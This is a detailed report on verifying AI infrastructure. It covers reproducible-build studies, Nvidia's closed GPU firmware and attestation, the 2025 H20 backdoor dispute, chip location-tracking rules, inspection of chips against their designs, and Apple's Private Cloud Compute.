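The largest study so far is *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* by Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025). They carried out 709,816 builds from 17 snapshots of the Nix package collection, spaced about four months apart from 2017 to 2023, and compared the results with the binaries that the project had published at the time. Over 99% of the packages still built. Apart from one dip, between 69% and 91% matched the published binaries bit for bit, and the share rose over the period.

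The share of matching Python packages fell to 6% in June 2020 because of a change in pip, Python's standard installer. By April 2023 it was above 98%. About 15% of the mismatches that the researchers could examine involved a build date, even though the advice to leave out build dates is well known.

The study tested each package separately. For every build, the researchers downloaded a prebuilt compiler and libraries from the project's official store. A backdoor in the official compiler could therefore have gone unnoticed, as in Thompson's attack.

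Debian has come further. In May 2026 Levsen, who works on reproducible builds there, reported that 97.2% of the packages specific to ordinary 64-bit PCs and servers matched in the coming release, forky. Problems remained in 512 source packages. In a separate test by Reproducible Builds, which deliberately varies the build conditions, 95.4% of forky's packages passed. Levsen's figure for security updates to the current release was lower, at 82.7%, but only 15 source packages accounted for the shortfall.

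That month Debian also announced in *bits from the release team* (2026) that it "must ship reproducible packages". New packages that others can't reproduce no longer move into the coming release, and neither do updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. Older packages that aren't reproducible may stay for now, and the release team can grant exceptions.

These results still depend on only a few rebuilders. Levsen counted five or six installations of the rebuilding software for Debian. He asked his audience whether they wanted to put all their trust in him, and encouraged them to set up their own installations.

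Software also becomes harder to rebuild as it ages. Reproducible Builds summarised a study of F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps, in which researchers tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid had previously reproduced. They built 83%, and 94% of those still matched. Most failures occurred because a component was no longer available. An operator who expects to investigate an old release should keep copies of everything needed to build it.

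Google's OSS Rebuild project tries to rebuild Python, JavaScript and Rust packages without requiring any work from their developers. *Introducing OSS Rebuild* (Suozzo, 2025) announced the project in July 2025. The software works out how the developers probably built a package, repeats the build and compares the result with the published file. If the two match, Google publishes signed build provenance. According to the project's page, it covers only the most popular packages in each language's package collection.

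Dietrich and White (2026), in *No Snake Oil*, tested OSS Rebuild and Macaron, a similar tool from Oracle, White's employer, on 10,449 releases of popular Python packages. The releases were all written entirely in Python, which should make them easy to rebuild. OSS Rebuild built 5,908 of them, and 1,131 of the results were identical to the published files. Macaron did no better, with 1,092 identical results.

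| Collection | What people rebuilt | Built successfully | Identical, as a share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nix, 2017–2023 | 709,816 builds | Over 99% | 69–91%, except in June 2020 |
| F-Droid | 18,904 versions that had matched before | 83% | 78% |
| Python packages, OSS Rebuild | 10,449 releases | 57% | 11% |
| Python packages, Macaron | The same 10,449 releases | 68% | 10% |

Nix packages are easier to reproduce than public Python packages, mostly because Nix stores the exact conditions of every official build, which lets anyone recreate them. The developers of a Python package may have used any version of any build tool, and outsiders have to guess which.

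Many of the differences were trivial. For example, a Python package contains a file that names the tool used to build it, so using a newer version of the tool changes the package. To allow for this, OSS Rebuild removes known harmless differences before it compares two files. Dietrich and White built a tool that does this with explicit rules and records which ones it applied. Among the OSS Rebuild results where they had confirmed that the source matched, their tool raised the share they could accept from about a fifth to 79%. These accepted results made up roughly 42% of all the releases in the test.

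This is close to the binary equivalence that British inspectors wanted from Huawei, and it has the same weakness. A bit-for-bit match requires no judgement, but a rule that ignores some differences might also ignore a malicious one. The researchers had to prevent attackers from faking the labels their tool relied on.

Macaron also sometimes had trouble finding the right source. For one package, it followed the official provenance to the version of the code that had started the release process. The package developers' system had updated the version number after that, so Macaron built version 1.5.1 instead of 1.5.2. Macaron's developers have since fixed the fault.

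Suozzo also wrote that OSS Rebuild can help detect backdoors like the one in XZ by monitoring builds for unusual behaviour. This seems plausible, since XZ's build script unpacked and ran code from a test file. But the announcement includes no measurements of how often the method would detect a backdoor or raise a false alarm.

### How much of an AI stack can people rebuild?

An operator who uses Debian can now check most of the Linux packages on a server. Container images are also becoming easier to check. According to Lebon (2026), in *Reproducible builds in Project Hummingbird*, Red Hat, a major Linux supplier, lets users rebuild the container images in one of its projects and compare them with the published ones. Lebon points out that a dishonest supplier could publish a harmless-looking SBOM and still put malware in the image, but a rebuild would expose the malware.

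The AI software itself is harder to rebuild. Neither OSS Rebuild nor Macaron builds Python packages with compiled parts, and PyTorch has many. Rebuilds can fail even for packages written only in Python. In Dietrich and White's tests, OSS Rebuild couldn't build one version of LiteLLM because it didn't support the project's build tool, and Macaron failed on another version because a component was missing. LiteLLM had already been attacked once that year, but a buyer couldn't have relied on either tool to rebuild those releases automatically.

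The best public evidence on whether PyTorch can be reproduced is old. In a GNU Guix (2021) discussion, two developers confirmed that they could reproduce PyTorch itself but not NNPACK, a maths library it used. Guix includes only free software, so this version did not use CUDA. In 2023 Vagrant Cascadian, a Debian contributor, found that PyTorch's audio library recorded the name of the folder where it was built. Cascadian wrote a patch to remove the name, and the package then built reproducibly in local tests. There seems to be no public record of outsiders reproducing PyTorch's official packages for Nvidia GPUs bit for bit.

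vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, illustrates the problem with GPU code. Techno Tim's *Running the Latest vLLM on the NVIDIA DGX Spark* describes a container that one enthusiast built for a small Nvidia computer. He fixed the version of every component, either by hash or by exact number, and set up an automatic test that builds the container twice and compares five files.

The test fails if, for example, the two builds have different lists of installed software or different hashes for Nvidia's open-source communication library. It records differences in the compiled parts of vLLM but doesn't fail because of them, since Nvidia's compiler can add information that varies between builds. Both builds run on the same machine under the same person's control. The test can detect accidental changes, but it wouldn't reveal a backdoor in the compiler or the machine.

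Nvidia's compiler also limits how far rebuilding can reduce the risk that Thompson described. Parts of the compiler are closed, so outsiders can't compile all of it from source or apply Wheeler's method to the whole. The open-source compiler Clang can replace some of it, but still needs Nvidia's closed assembler to produce the final GPU instructions. Everyone who rebuilds vLLM for Nvidia's chips therefore uses at least that same assembler.

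Some companies describe their complete AI server images as reproducible. The image for Confer, a private AI chat service, includes Ubuntu, Nvidia's drivers and vLLM. According to openinertia's *Confer Image*, a copy of the project's code, third parties can reproduce every version in its public log. Tinfoil, which also runs AI models on servers designed to keep data private, describes its image as byte-for-byte reproducible from fixed inputs.

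Two people can build identical images even when part of the image is closed. If both download the same Nvidia driver, check its hash and copy it into the image, their results can match without either of them knowing what the driver does. They have reproduced the assembly of the image but not the driver. Anyone relying on such an image should ask which components were compiled from source and which were copied as finished files. The same question applies to Debian's figures, because its rebuilding service also covers packages of closed firmware.

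Checking the assembly is still worthwhile because it prevents the company that runs the service from secretly adding something of its own, which is a different risk from a backdoor in Nvidia's driver. The check requires some care, however. Slides from a talk at FOSDEM (2024), a conference for open-source developers, recommend building system images in a sandbox with fixed package versions. They advise against Dockerfiles, the usual recipes for containers, because they allow too many uncontrolled steps.

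AMD's ROCm, its counterpart to CUDA, ought to be easier to verify because most of its source is open, but there is little evidence that anyone has verified it. In June 2026 Lamb (2026), a Debian developer, submitted a patch to make the rocm-docs-core package reproducible. That package builds ROCm's documentation, so the patch doesn't show whether the maths libraries that run on the GPU are reproducible. AMD's GPUs also depend on closed firmware.

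| Layer | Can outsiders rebuild it? | Evidence or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Linux packages | Mostly | 97.2% match in Debian's coming release |
| Packages written only in Python | Sometimes | About one in ten releases matches exactly |
| PyTorch without CUDA | Nearly, in 2021 | One maths library did not match |
| vLLM for Nvidia GPUs | Partly | The compiled parts may vary, and the compiler is partly closed |
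| ROCm libraries | Possibly | Mostly open source, but no published results |
| Nvidia's cuBLAS and cuDNN | No | Closed source |
| GPU firmware | No | Closed source |

Model weights are outside this table, because rebuilding them would mean repeating the training run.

### Is it worth the cost?

Many people in industry think reproducible builds are out of reach. Malka and colleagues cite an earlier study that interviewed 24 experts, who mentioned the workload, a lack of support within organisations and the difficulty of getting other projects to cooperate.

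Computing time is the smaller part of the cost. The 709,816 Nix builds took 14,296 hours, an average of about 73 seconds each. At an illustrative $1 per machine-hour, they would cost about $14,300, or two cents per package. Large programs such as PyTorch take much longer than average, but an operator that spends millions on GPUs could easily afford to build them.

Labour costs more. Debian's contributors have fixed 4,347 reproducibility bugs, according to Levsen. AI software also changes quickly. *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (Luu, 2026) reports that vLLM's developers accepted 1,918 changes in June 2026, about 64 a day. Any of these changes could introduce a new difference between builds.

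But an operator has to rebuild only the versions it installs, and it can share the work. Debian's contributors sent most of their fixes to the original projects, so other distributions benefit too. Malka and colleagues examined 100 cases in which a Nix package had become reproducible. In 76 of them the cause was a routine update, and in 93 nobody had mentioned reproducibility. Many improvements therefore reach users without any effort from them. AI may reduce the remaining work. Suozzo reported in 2025 that language models could help work out how to build a package from its written instructions, and models have improved a great deal since.

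The benefits are also still incomplete. Malka and colleagues argue that users need signed results from independent builders, stores of finished binaries, and installers that compare the two automatically. Little of this existed in early 2025. Debian now has a tool that lists the installed packages that others have failed to reproduce. In Levsen's example, it listed 60 of the system's 2,268 packages. The tool only reports these packages and doesn't stop anyone from installing them.

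Spending more money would not let an outside buyer rebuild the closed parts of an AI cluster. Nvidia could build its libraries and firmware in several separate environments, as SolarWinds now does with its software, or let selected inspectors repeat the builds. Without Nvidia's cooperation, a buyer can check only whether a server is running the files Nvidia released.

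## Nvidia's closed GPU firmware and its remote checks

In July 2025, China's internet regulator called in Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within American export limits. Nvidia answered that its chips have no backdoors or kill switches, which are functions that let someone disable a device remotely. Outsiders had no good way to check this, because most of the firmware that controls Nvidia's GPUs is closed.

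### The dispute over the H20

The Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia on 31 July, about two weeks after the Trump administration had let the company resume H20 sales to China. The regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025). It demanded an explanation and supporting documents.

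China's public statement about Nvidia's H20 chip, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), gave two pieces of evidence for a backdoor risk. Unnamed American AI experts had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down was mature, and American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips. The statement didn't name a firmware version or describe a test.

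Lawmakers had indeed called for tracking. Two members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May, and a week before the summons, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location checks on advanced chips. These proposals gave Beijing a reason for suspicion, but they didn't show that the H20 already had such a function. Lawmakers would have had little need to demand tracking if they knew the chips could already do it, although they might not have known about a secret function.

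State media went further than the regulator. An account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV said that a hardware backdoor could allow remote shutdown and that the H20 was neither advanced nor safe, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H20 chips 'unsafe for China', says Chinese state media* (2025).

In its fullest reply, a blog post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia argued that a built-in kill switch would help hackers and destroy trust in American technology. Its main example was the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip with built-in access for the US government. Researchers found fundamental flaws in that chip. Nvidia also compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

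These are good reasons not to build a backdoor, but they aren't evidence that nobody built one. Crypto AG could have published much the same text. Jiang (2025) reported in the South China Morning Post that the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, had called for "convincing proof of security". Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, complained more specifically that Nvidia's denial lacked technical evidence. According to Chinascope, he thought building trust would require technical audits, code reviews or third-party checks.

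Nvidia does submit some products to outside testing. The H100, a more powerful chip of the same generation, is certified under FIPS 140-3, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* by Corsec, the consultancy that helped Nvidia get the certificate. But Juniper's firewalls were certified under the predecessor to FIPS 140-3 and still had a dangerous weakness, so a certificate doesn't rule one out.

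The summons carried little legal risk for Nvidia, since Geopolitechs puts the maximum fine for a company at 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). A formal security review was the greater danger. The American memory maker Micron failed one in 2023, less than two months after the review began, and some Chinese operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's chips.

China had not opened such a review of Nvidia when it issued the summons, but it could discourage purchases without one. By mid-August, authorities had sent notices urging companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Later that month, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he hoped the company's answer to Beijing would be enough (Fortune, 2025). China has since moved its state buyers towards domestic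 chips.

### What could have settled it

Beijing could have proved its case by demonstrating a single backdoor in the H20. Chinese laboratories had the chips, and Nvidia distributes much of its firmware as binary files, which specialists could have reverse-engineered. Failing to find a backdoor would have been much weaker evidence that none existed, because inspectors can easily miss one in a binary.

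Inspectors could also have monitored a server's network traffic. The H20 has no network connection of its own, so it would have to report its location through its server. A shutdown command would have to arrive through the server's network card, its management controller or a software update. An operator who blocked every unapproved connection would therefore make tracking and remote shutdown much harder.

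Isolation can't rule out a kill switch entirely, because one could work without an outside signal. It might disable the chip after a certain date, or when the chip processed a particular sequence of numbers. Years of trouble-free use would be weak evidence that no kill switch exists, since a government would probably save one for a crisis.

Nvidia could have offered stronger evidence by letting inspectors read its firmware's source code and rebuild the binaries, as Huawei eventually did for some products in Britain. The inspectors would still have had to trust the chip's circuits. American export rules might have prevented Nvidia from showing its designs to Chinese officials. A laboratory in a third country could have avoided part of that problem if both governments had accepted it.

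### An open driver and closed firmware

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), from IBM Research and Ohio State University, is the most detailed outside study of how Nvidia protects its GPUs. It examines the H100's confidential computing mode, which is meant to protect a customer's data and programs even from the company running the server. Nvidia's public documents left many technical details undefined, so the researchers had to reconstruct the system from patents, a conference talk and experiments.

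When the GPU starts, a small internal processor called the Foundation Security Processor boots first. The open kernel driver on the server then sends it several closed firmware files. The security processor checks that Nvidia signed them and launches the main one on another internal processor, the GPU System Processor, which initialises the GPU and manages its resources. An owner can read all of the driver's source code and still not know what the firmware files do.

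| Part | Open source? | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel driver | Yes | Read, change and rebuild it |
| Tools for requesting and checking attestation reports | Yes | Read them and run them independently |
| CUDA runtime and user-mode driver | No | Watch their calls to other software |
| Firmware on the GPU's processors | No | Hash the files and analyse the binaries |
| Circuits and built-in keys | No | Very little without the design files |

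The researchers added monitoring code to the open driver to record how the driver communicated with the GPU. For the closed CUDA software, they loaded modified libraries that let them observe events indirectly. They reported all their security findings to Nvidia.

Even so, Gu and colleagues couldn't settle some basic questions, including which processor handles attestation. Nvidia said in a 2023 talk that the Foundation Security Processor does, but named another processor, SEC2, in its patents. The researchers think the task probably moved during development. They add that the choice doesn't affect security, since a user has to trust both processors. But a buyer who relies on attestation reports can't tell from public documents which processor writes them.

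The GPU rejects any firmware without Nvidia's signature. This protects owners from intruders who try to install altered firmware, but it also prevents owners from installing their own. Even if Nvidia published the source code, an operator who found a suspicious function could not remove it and load the corrected version unless Nvidia signed it.

### What it costs to leave CUDA

A large customer might try to make access to the firmware a condition of buying, but CUDA makes switching to another vendor expensive.

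Custom GPU code makes it harder for large AI developers to leave Nvidia, as it does for Chinese buyers who move to Huawei's chips. These developers usually also have communication software tuned to Nvidia's network links and engineers who know Nvidia's debugging tools. After switching, they must check that long training runs still give equally good results, since small rounding differences can accumulate.

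Take an operator with 10,000 GPUs that cost $2 an hour each to run, or about $175 million a year. The figures are illustrative:

| Cost of switching | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting custom routines | 50 routines, four weeks each, at $300,000 per engineer-year | $1.2 million |
| Testing and tuning | The whole cluster unproductive for 30 days | $14.4 million |
| Lower efficiency | 10% less output for the first year | $17.5 million |
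| **Total** | | **$33.1 million** |

Rewriting the code is the smallest cost of switching away from Nvidia. AI models that write programs should reduce it further, but the operator would have to test the new code on real hardware and might get less performance from each chip until its engineers learned to tune it. These costs would make it hard for the operator to threaten to leave if Nvidia refused an audit.

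China had far more bargaining power than any single company because it could close its whole market to Nvidia, but this didn't lead to a public inspection. Nvidia now tells investors to expect no revenue from China, although it made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips sold to the region in the three months to October 2026, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Chinese buyers also had difficulty switching away from Nvidia. Ding Ming, an executive at a Chinese medical AI company, said in 2025 that domestic chips met his company's needs in some situations but that the software and tools around them needed more time, according to Chinascope.

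### How GPU attestation works

Nvidia offers its customers remote attestation instead of source code. The confidential AI paper *EnclaveX* (2026) and Nvidia's documents describe how this works on Nvidia GPUs. The verifier, the party that does the check, can be the customer, the cloud operator or Nvidia.

1. The verifier sends the GPU a new random number, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a current one.
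2. The GPU measures its firmware and settings by calculating hashes of them.
3. It signs the hashes and the random number with an attestation key. This key depends on an identity key that Nvidia has burned into the chip during manufacture.
4. The verifier follows a chain of certificates from the attestation key back to Nvidia and asks an Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of them.
5. The verifier reads which versions of the driver and the VBIOS (the GPU's start-up firmware) are present, then downloads Nvidia's reference values for those versions.
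6. It compares the hashes. If all of them match, the GPU passes.

In symbols, let *f* be the firmware, *h*(*f*) its hash and *r* the reference value. A correctly signed report passes if

*h*(*f*) = *r*.

Nvidia writes the GPU firmware, publishes the reference hash for checking it, and certifies the key that signs the GPU's attestation report. If Nvidia put a backdoor into the firmware, it would publish the hash of the new version as the reference value, and the check would still pass. A pass therefore shows that the firmware is Nvidia's and that nobody has altered it since, but not what the firmware does.

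| Problem | Would attestation expose it? |
|---|---|
| A counterfeit GPU | Yes, because it has no valid Nvidia key |
| An employee of the cloud provider installs altered firmware | Yes, because the hash changes |
| A server still runs old firmware with a known flaw | Yes, if the verifier rejects old versions |
| Intruders alter the firmware while Nvidia is building it | Probably not |
| Nvidia adds a backdoor, willingly or under orders | No |
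| The chip's circuits contain a kill switch | No |

The fourth case resembles the attack on SolarWinds. Nvidia says it generates its reference values as part of the VBIOS build. If intruders changed the firmware during that build, the process would probably hash the altered version and publish the result as correct.

Attestation is still useful to a customer who trusts Nvidia but not the company renting out the GPUs. That company's staff can load altered firmware or tamper with a server between rentals, and without attestation the customer would be unlikely to notice. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a proposal for checking AI systems that assess grant applications, notes that the strength of an attestation report depends on how much the verifier trusts the hardware maker's attestation system.

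Attestation wouldn't have addressed Beijing's complaint about remote shutdown. Gu and colleagues point out that confidential computing protects the secrecy and integrity of data but doesn't ensure that the machine will keep working.

Passing a remote check would be more informative if the reference values came from someone other than Nvidia. Inspectors could read the firmware's source, build it themselves and publish the resulting hashes. A public log of every firmware release would also make it harder to give one customer a special version, as Crypto AG did with its cipher machines. Apple already attests its AI servers against publicly logged software.

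### Attacks with physical access

The GPU's report covers only part of the machine. A customer's program runs mostly on the server's main processor, so Nvidia's confidential computing depends on similar protection from Intel or AMD processors, which isolate the customer's virtual machine and sign a separate report on the software it started with. The customer must therefore trust keys from two companies.

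In October 2025 *TEE.fail*, by researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, showed that someone with physical access to a server could undermine these reports. The attack recovered signing keys from current Intel and AMD processors. Nvidia's system relies on the main processor's protected virtual machine, and the researchers said their attack "also breaks GPU attestation", according to SecurityWeek. A customer could receive a valid report while its work ran without the promised protection.

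Intel acknowledged the research in a notice also titled *TEE.fail* (2025) but maintained that its technology is not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. Neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix, according to SC Media.

That position is defensible for a company that keeps servers in its own guarded building, since an attacker would have to get into the building first. It is less reassuring for someone who rents a machine abroad, because the cloud provider's staff have physical access to it, and protection from the provider is one of the main reasons to buy confidential computing. That customer also needs to know who can enter the building and open the servers, which attestation can't establish.

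### Fleet Intelligence

In its 2025 blog post, Nvidia contrasted kill switches with optional software that the user controls, such as "find my phone". Four months later, it announced monitoring software of roughly this type for data centres. Nvidia described the service as opt-in and installed by the customer, and repeated that its GPUs have no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. The service, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

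An operator installs a small program, the agent, on each server. The agent collects data such as temperature, power use, errors and firmware versions, and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The agent can read the server's settings but not change them. On the two newest GPU generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it also collects attestation evidence, which Nvidia's servers check daily or on demand. The H20 belongs to the older Hopper generation, which the service can monitor but not attest.

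The agent is open source, so operators can read its code and see which data leave their servers. But they can't see how Nvidia stores and combines the data, because the service that receives them is closed. Nvidia's attestation service returns only a pass or a fail. Operators who doubt that result can run Nvidia's open attestation tools themselves, but these still need Nvidia's certificates and reference values.

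Nvidia has made participation less voluntary in stages. During 2026 it began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official partners, which brings preferred access to its chips, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require the service for non-US "neoclouds", AI cloud providers that specialise in renting out GPUs. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* notes that the service had been largely opt-in until then.

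The service's purpose also changed. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that neoclouds will use it to show US Commerce Department auditors which chips they have and where, and that Nvidia will check customers' sites after delivery. The announcement came three days before Huang testified to the Senate about how Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* describes a wider overhaul that includes three new senior posts.

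Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, a small share of the total given that buyers in China alone acquired millions of AI chips in 2025. TecnoAndroid points out that the number of GPUs covered doesn't measure how well the service prevents smuggling. Nvidia has given no timetable for the new requirement. *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) found no published enforcement procedures or penalties.

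Nor has Nvidia explained how it will verify locations. Tom's Hardware reported in 2025 that the company had developed software that estimates a GPU's position partly from network delays. The principle is simple. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so if a reply takes *t* seconds to come back, the GPU can be at most

*d* = 200,000 × *t* / 2 kilometres

away. If a GPU answers a computer in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it must be within 400 kilometres. A GPU in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds, so such a quick reply would rule Shenzhen out.

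A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, since the network may be busy. The reply must also carry a signature from the GPU's key, or another computer nearby could answer for it. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that Nvidia's standard attestation report does not show where a machine is. The paper also uses timing to reject false location claims, which is easier than finding the true location.

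A smuggler would presumably not install the agent, so auditors would mostly look for GPUs that weren't reporting. If a cloud company had bought 10,000 GPUs and only 9,400 appeared in the service, auditors could ask to see the other 600, some of which might be broken or in storage. The service also doesn't show who is renting a GPU, which the American remote-access rule from November covers separately.

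Fleet Intelligence partly supports Beijing's warning about tracking, but it isn't evidence of a backdoor, because the software is visible and GPU owners know they are installing it. Nvidia's description of the agent as read-only also doesn't support the claim about remote shutdown.

However, owners are now less free to withhold their agreement. A neocloud that depends on CUDA can't easily refuse Nvidia's terms, and may lose its supply of chips if it does. The new requirement gives Nvidia and the US government assurance about the cloud company, rather than giving the company the assurance it wanted about Nvidia's firmware. European providers that advertise their independence from the United States may struggle to explain this to their customers.

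### The location-verification bills

Congress may soon legally require some form of tracking. The original text of the Chip Security Act would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification in advanced chips before their export, using techniques feasible at the time, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. A House committee approved a version in March 2026. That version would also require chip makers to report credible signs of diversion and the department to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

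By November the Senate had included the act in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reports that the last lawmaker whose approval the act needed agreed on 3 December to keep it in the final package. The act is not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

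Eastland describes the current requirement as "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", which software such as Fleet Intelligence could satisfy. An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. The package containing the requirement would also block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, so most owners who have to prove where their GPUs are will be outside China.

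None of these accounts describes a requirement for a kill switch. In *'Kill switch'* (2026), a newspaper column, the economic analyst Pranjal Sharma notes that no chip maker is widely known to have admitted disabling chips already in use over an export violation. He fears that future chips may include the function without their buyers knowing. The American debate has been public so far, but a public law does little to reassure a buyer who worries about a secret order. Nvidia's assurances from 2025 describe its position at that time, which a later law could override.

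### Comparing a chip with its design

Attestation also assumes that the GPU's circuits are the ones Nvidia designed. Nvidia sends its designs to a manufacturer such as TSMC, and someone there could in principle alter them. A team led by researchers in Bochum, Germany, has tested whether an inspector could detect such changes by photographing a finished chip.

For *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues used four chips from the 90, 65, 40 and 28-nanometre generations. One of the researchers had designed the chips and still had the design files. The team couldn't change the finished chips, so one group made 40 small changes to the files. This created the same kind of mismatch between chip and files as a factory would by departing from the design.

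A second group, which didn't know where the changes were, removed the chips' upper layers and took thousands of pictures with an electron microscope. Software then compared the pictures with the altered files one standard cell (a small ready-made circuit used to build chips) at a time. The group found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip, the most advanced of the four.

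The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, or one for every 3,000. People can review 500 pictures by hand. A modern GPU has far more cells and much smaller features than any of these chips, so the imaging and the review would be harder. The study also doesn't show how many changes an inspector would miss.

The method also needs the design files, which Nvidia has commercial reasons to keep secret. Chinese inspectors could have photographed an H20, but without the files they would have had nothing to compare the pictures with. If Nvidia did supply the files, a match would show that the factory had followed them, but it would not reveal a kill switch in Nvidia's own design, which would appear in both the files and the chip.

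Imaging also destroys the chip, so an inspector can examine only a sample. If a factory altered every chip, one might be enough. If it altered only a fraction *a* of them, the chance that a random sample of *n* includes at least one is

1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ.

If 1% of GPUs were altered (*a* = 1%), a buyer would have to destroy 299 GPUs for a 95% chance of including at least one altered one. At an illustrative $30,000 each, that would cost about $9 million, excluding the microscope.

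## Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Nvidia's customers can check that a GPU is running genuine Nvidia firmware, but they can't easily find out what that firmware does. Apple has gone further by letting anyone download and examine the software on its Private Cloud Compute (PCC) servers, which handle AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or other Apple device. Apple designed the original servers' chips, operating system and most of their other software, so users have to rely on one company for nearly everything.

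People use PCC for ordinary tasks. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, found that a Mac could proofread a text locally but sent it to PCC for a summary. The Mac didn't notify the user when it sent the text, and had no setting to keep all AI tasks on the device.

PCC's servers have to read what users send, because a language model needs the text itself. By contrast, Apple can encrypt a message between two phones so that its servers pass it on without being able to read it. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), an early review by a security company, noted that they did not yet scale to language models. A user's privacy therefore depends on the server software using the text only to produce the answer and then deleting it.

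### One request, from phone to server

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a long email. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company's original description of the design, and the study by Dittmar and colleagues explain what happens:

1. The phone proves to an Apple service that it may use PCC and gets a long-lived token, which it exchanges for a batch of one-time tokens. Apple signs the tokens without seeing their contents, so it can't tell later which device received which token.
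2. The phone contacts PCC through a relay that another company runs. The relay sees the phone's internet address but can't read the request, and Apple doesn't see the address.
3. Apple's load balancer, which spreads work across the cluster, suggests a group of servers.
4. The phone checks each server's attestation, which lists hashes of all the code on the server. It also checks the certificate that Apple issued for that server's key.
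5. The phone checks that the hashes match a release in Apple's public transparency log. If they don't, it sends that server nothing.
6. The phone encrypts the email so that only the servers that passed can read it.
7. One of them decrypts the email, runs the model, returns the summary and deletes the email. The server also changes its disk encryption key at every restart, which makes anything left on the disk unreadable.

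Apple's reference values, unlike Nvidia's, are in a public log, and each one belongs to a file that outsiders can examine.

### How the log exposes special versions

Crypto AG could sell secure machines to some governments and weak ones to others because no customer could see what the rest had received. Apple's public log of its server software is meant to prevent this kind of selective tampering. To copy one person's emails, perhaps under a secret government order, Apple would need an altered version of the software. Phones would not send data to a server running that version unless its hash was in the log, where everyone could see it.

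Apple can add entries to the log but can't remove one without outsiders noticing. Such logs usually arrange their entries in a tree of hashes. The single hash at the top depends on every entry, so changing an old entry would change the top hash. The tree also makes checking quick, since a phone needs only about 20 hashes to confirm that one entry is among a million.

An operator could try to get around the log by showing one phone a false copy of it. The false copy's top hash would differ from the one everybody else sees, but someone would have to compare the two to notice. Apple's research tools can check the log's consistency, and users can look up on their own devices which server software handled their requests, but few people are likely to do so.

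Apple promises to publish each release within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if an update replaces it. Phones can use the release in the meantime, so Apple could still run a malicious version for some weeks. But the log would keep permanent evidence of that version, and if Apple never published the file, researchers would see a hash with no matching software. The log deters misconduct by making discovery more likely.

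An attacker who took over a few servers would face another obstacle, because the load balancer doesn't know whose request it is handling and so can't steer one person's requests to those servers. Suppose one server in 10,000 is compromised and a phone encrypts each request for 50 servers chosen at random. These figures are illustrative. The chance that the compromised server could decrypt a particular request is

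50 / 10,000 = 0.5%.

Over 1,000 requests, however, the chance that the attacker could decrypt at least one is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. Frequent users are therefore protected mainly because the attacker doesn't know which requests are theirs, although a decrypted request can still identify its user if it contains, for example, an email with their name.

### What outsiders can inspect

Apple publishes every production release of the PCC software, including the operating system, the applications, the start-up code and the firmware of the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor in Apple's chips. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a research environment in which anyone with a suitable Mac can run a release in a virtual machine, alter it and watch what it does. The company pays up to $1 million for a way to take control of a server remotely, and up to $100,000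 for a way to run code that attestation doesn't cover.

Apple publishes source code only for selected components, under a limited licence. These include the programs that create and check attestations and the one that filters the servers' logs. The research environment comes with demonstration models rather than the ones that answer users' requests.

Dittmar and colleagues point out that PCC has no reproducible builds, so outsiders can't confirm that the published source produces the published binaries. British inspectors had a similar problem with Huawei, but they started with source code and struggled to show that operators were using it, whereas PCC researchers start with the binary. They can hash it, find the hash in the log and know that phones accept servers running exactly that file.

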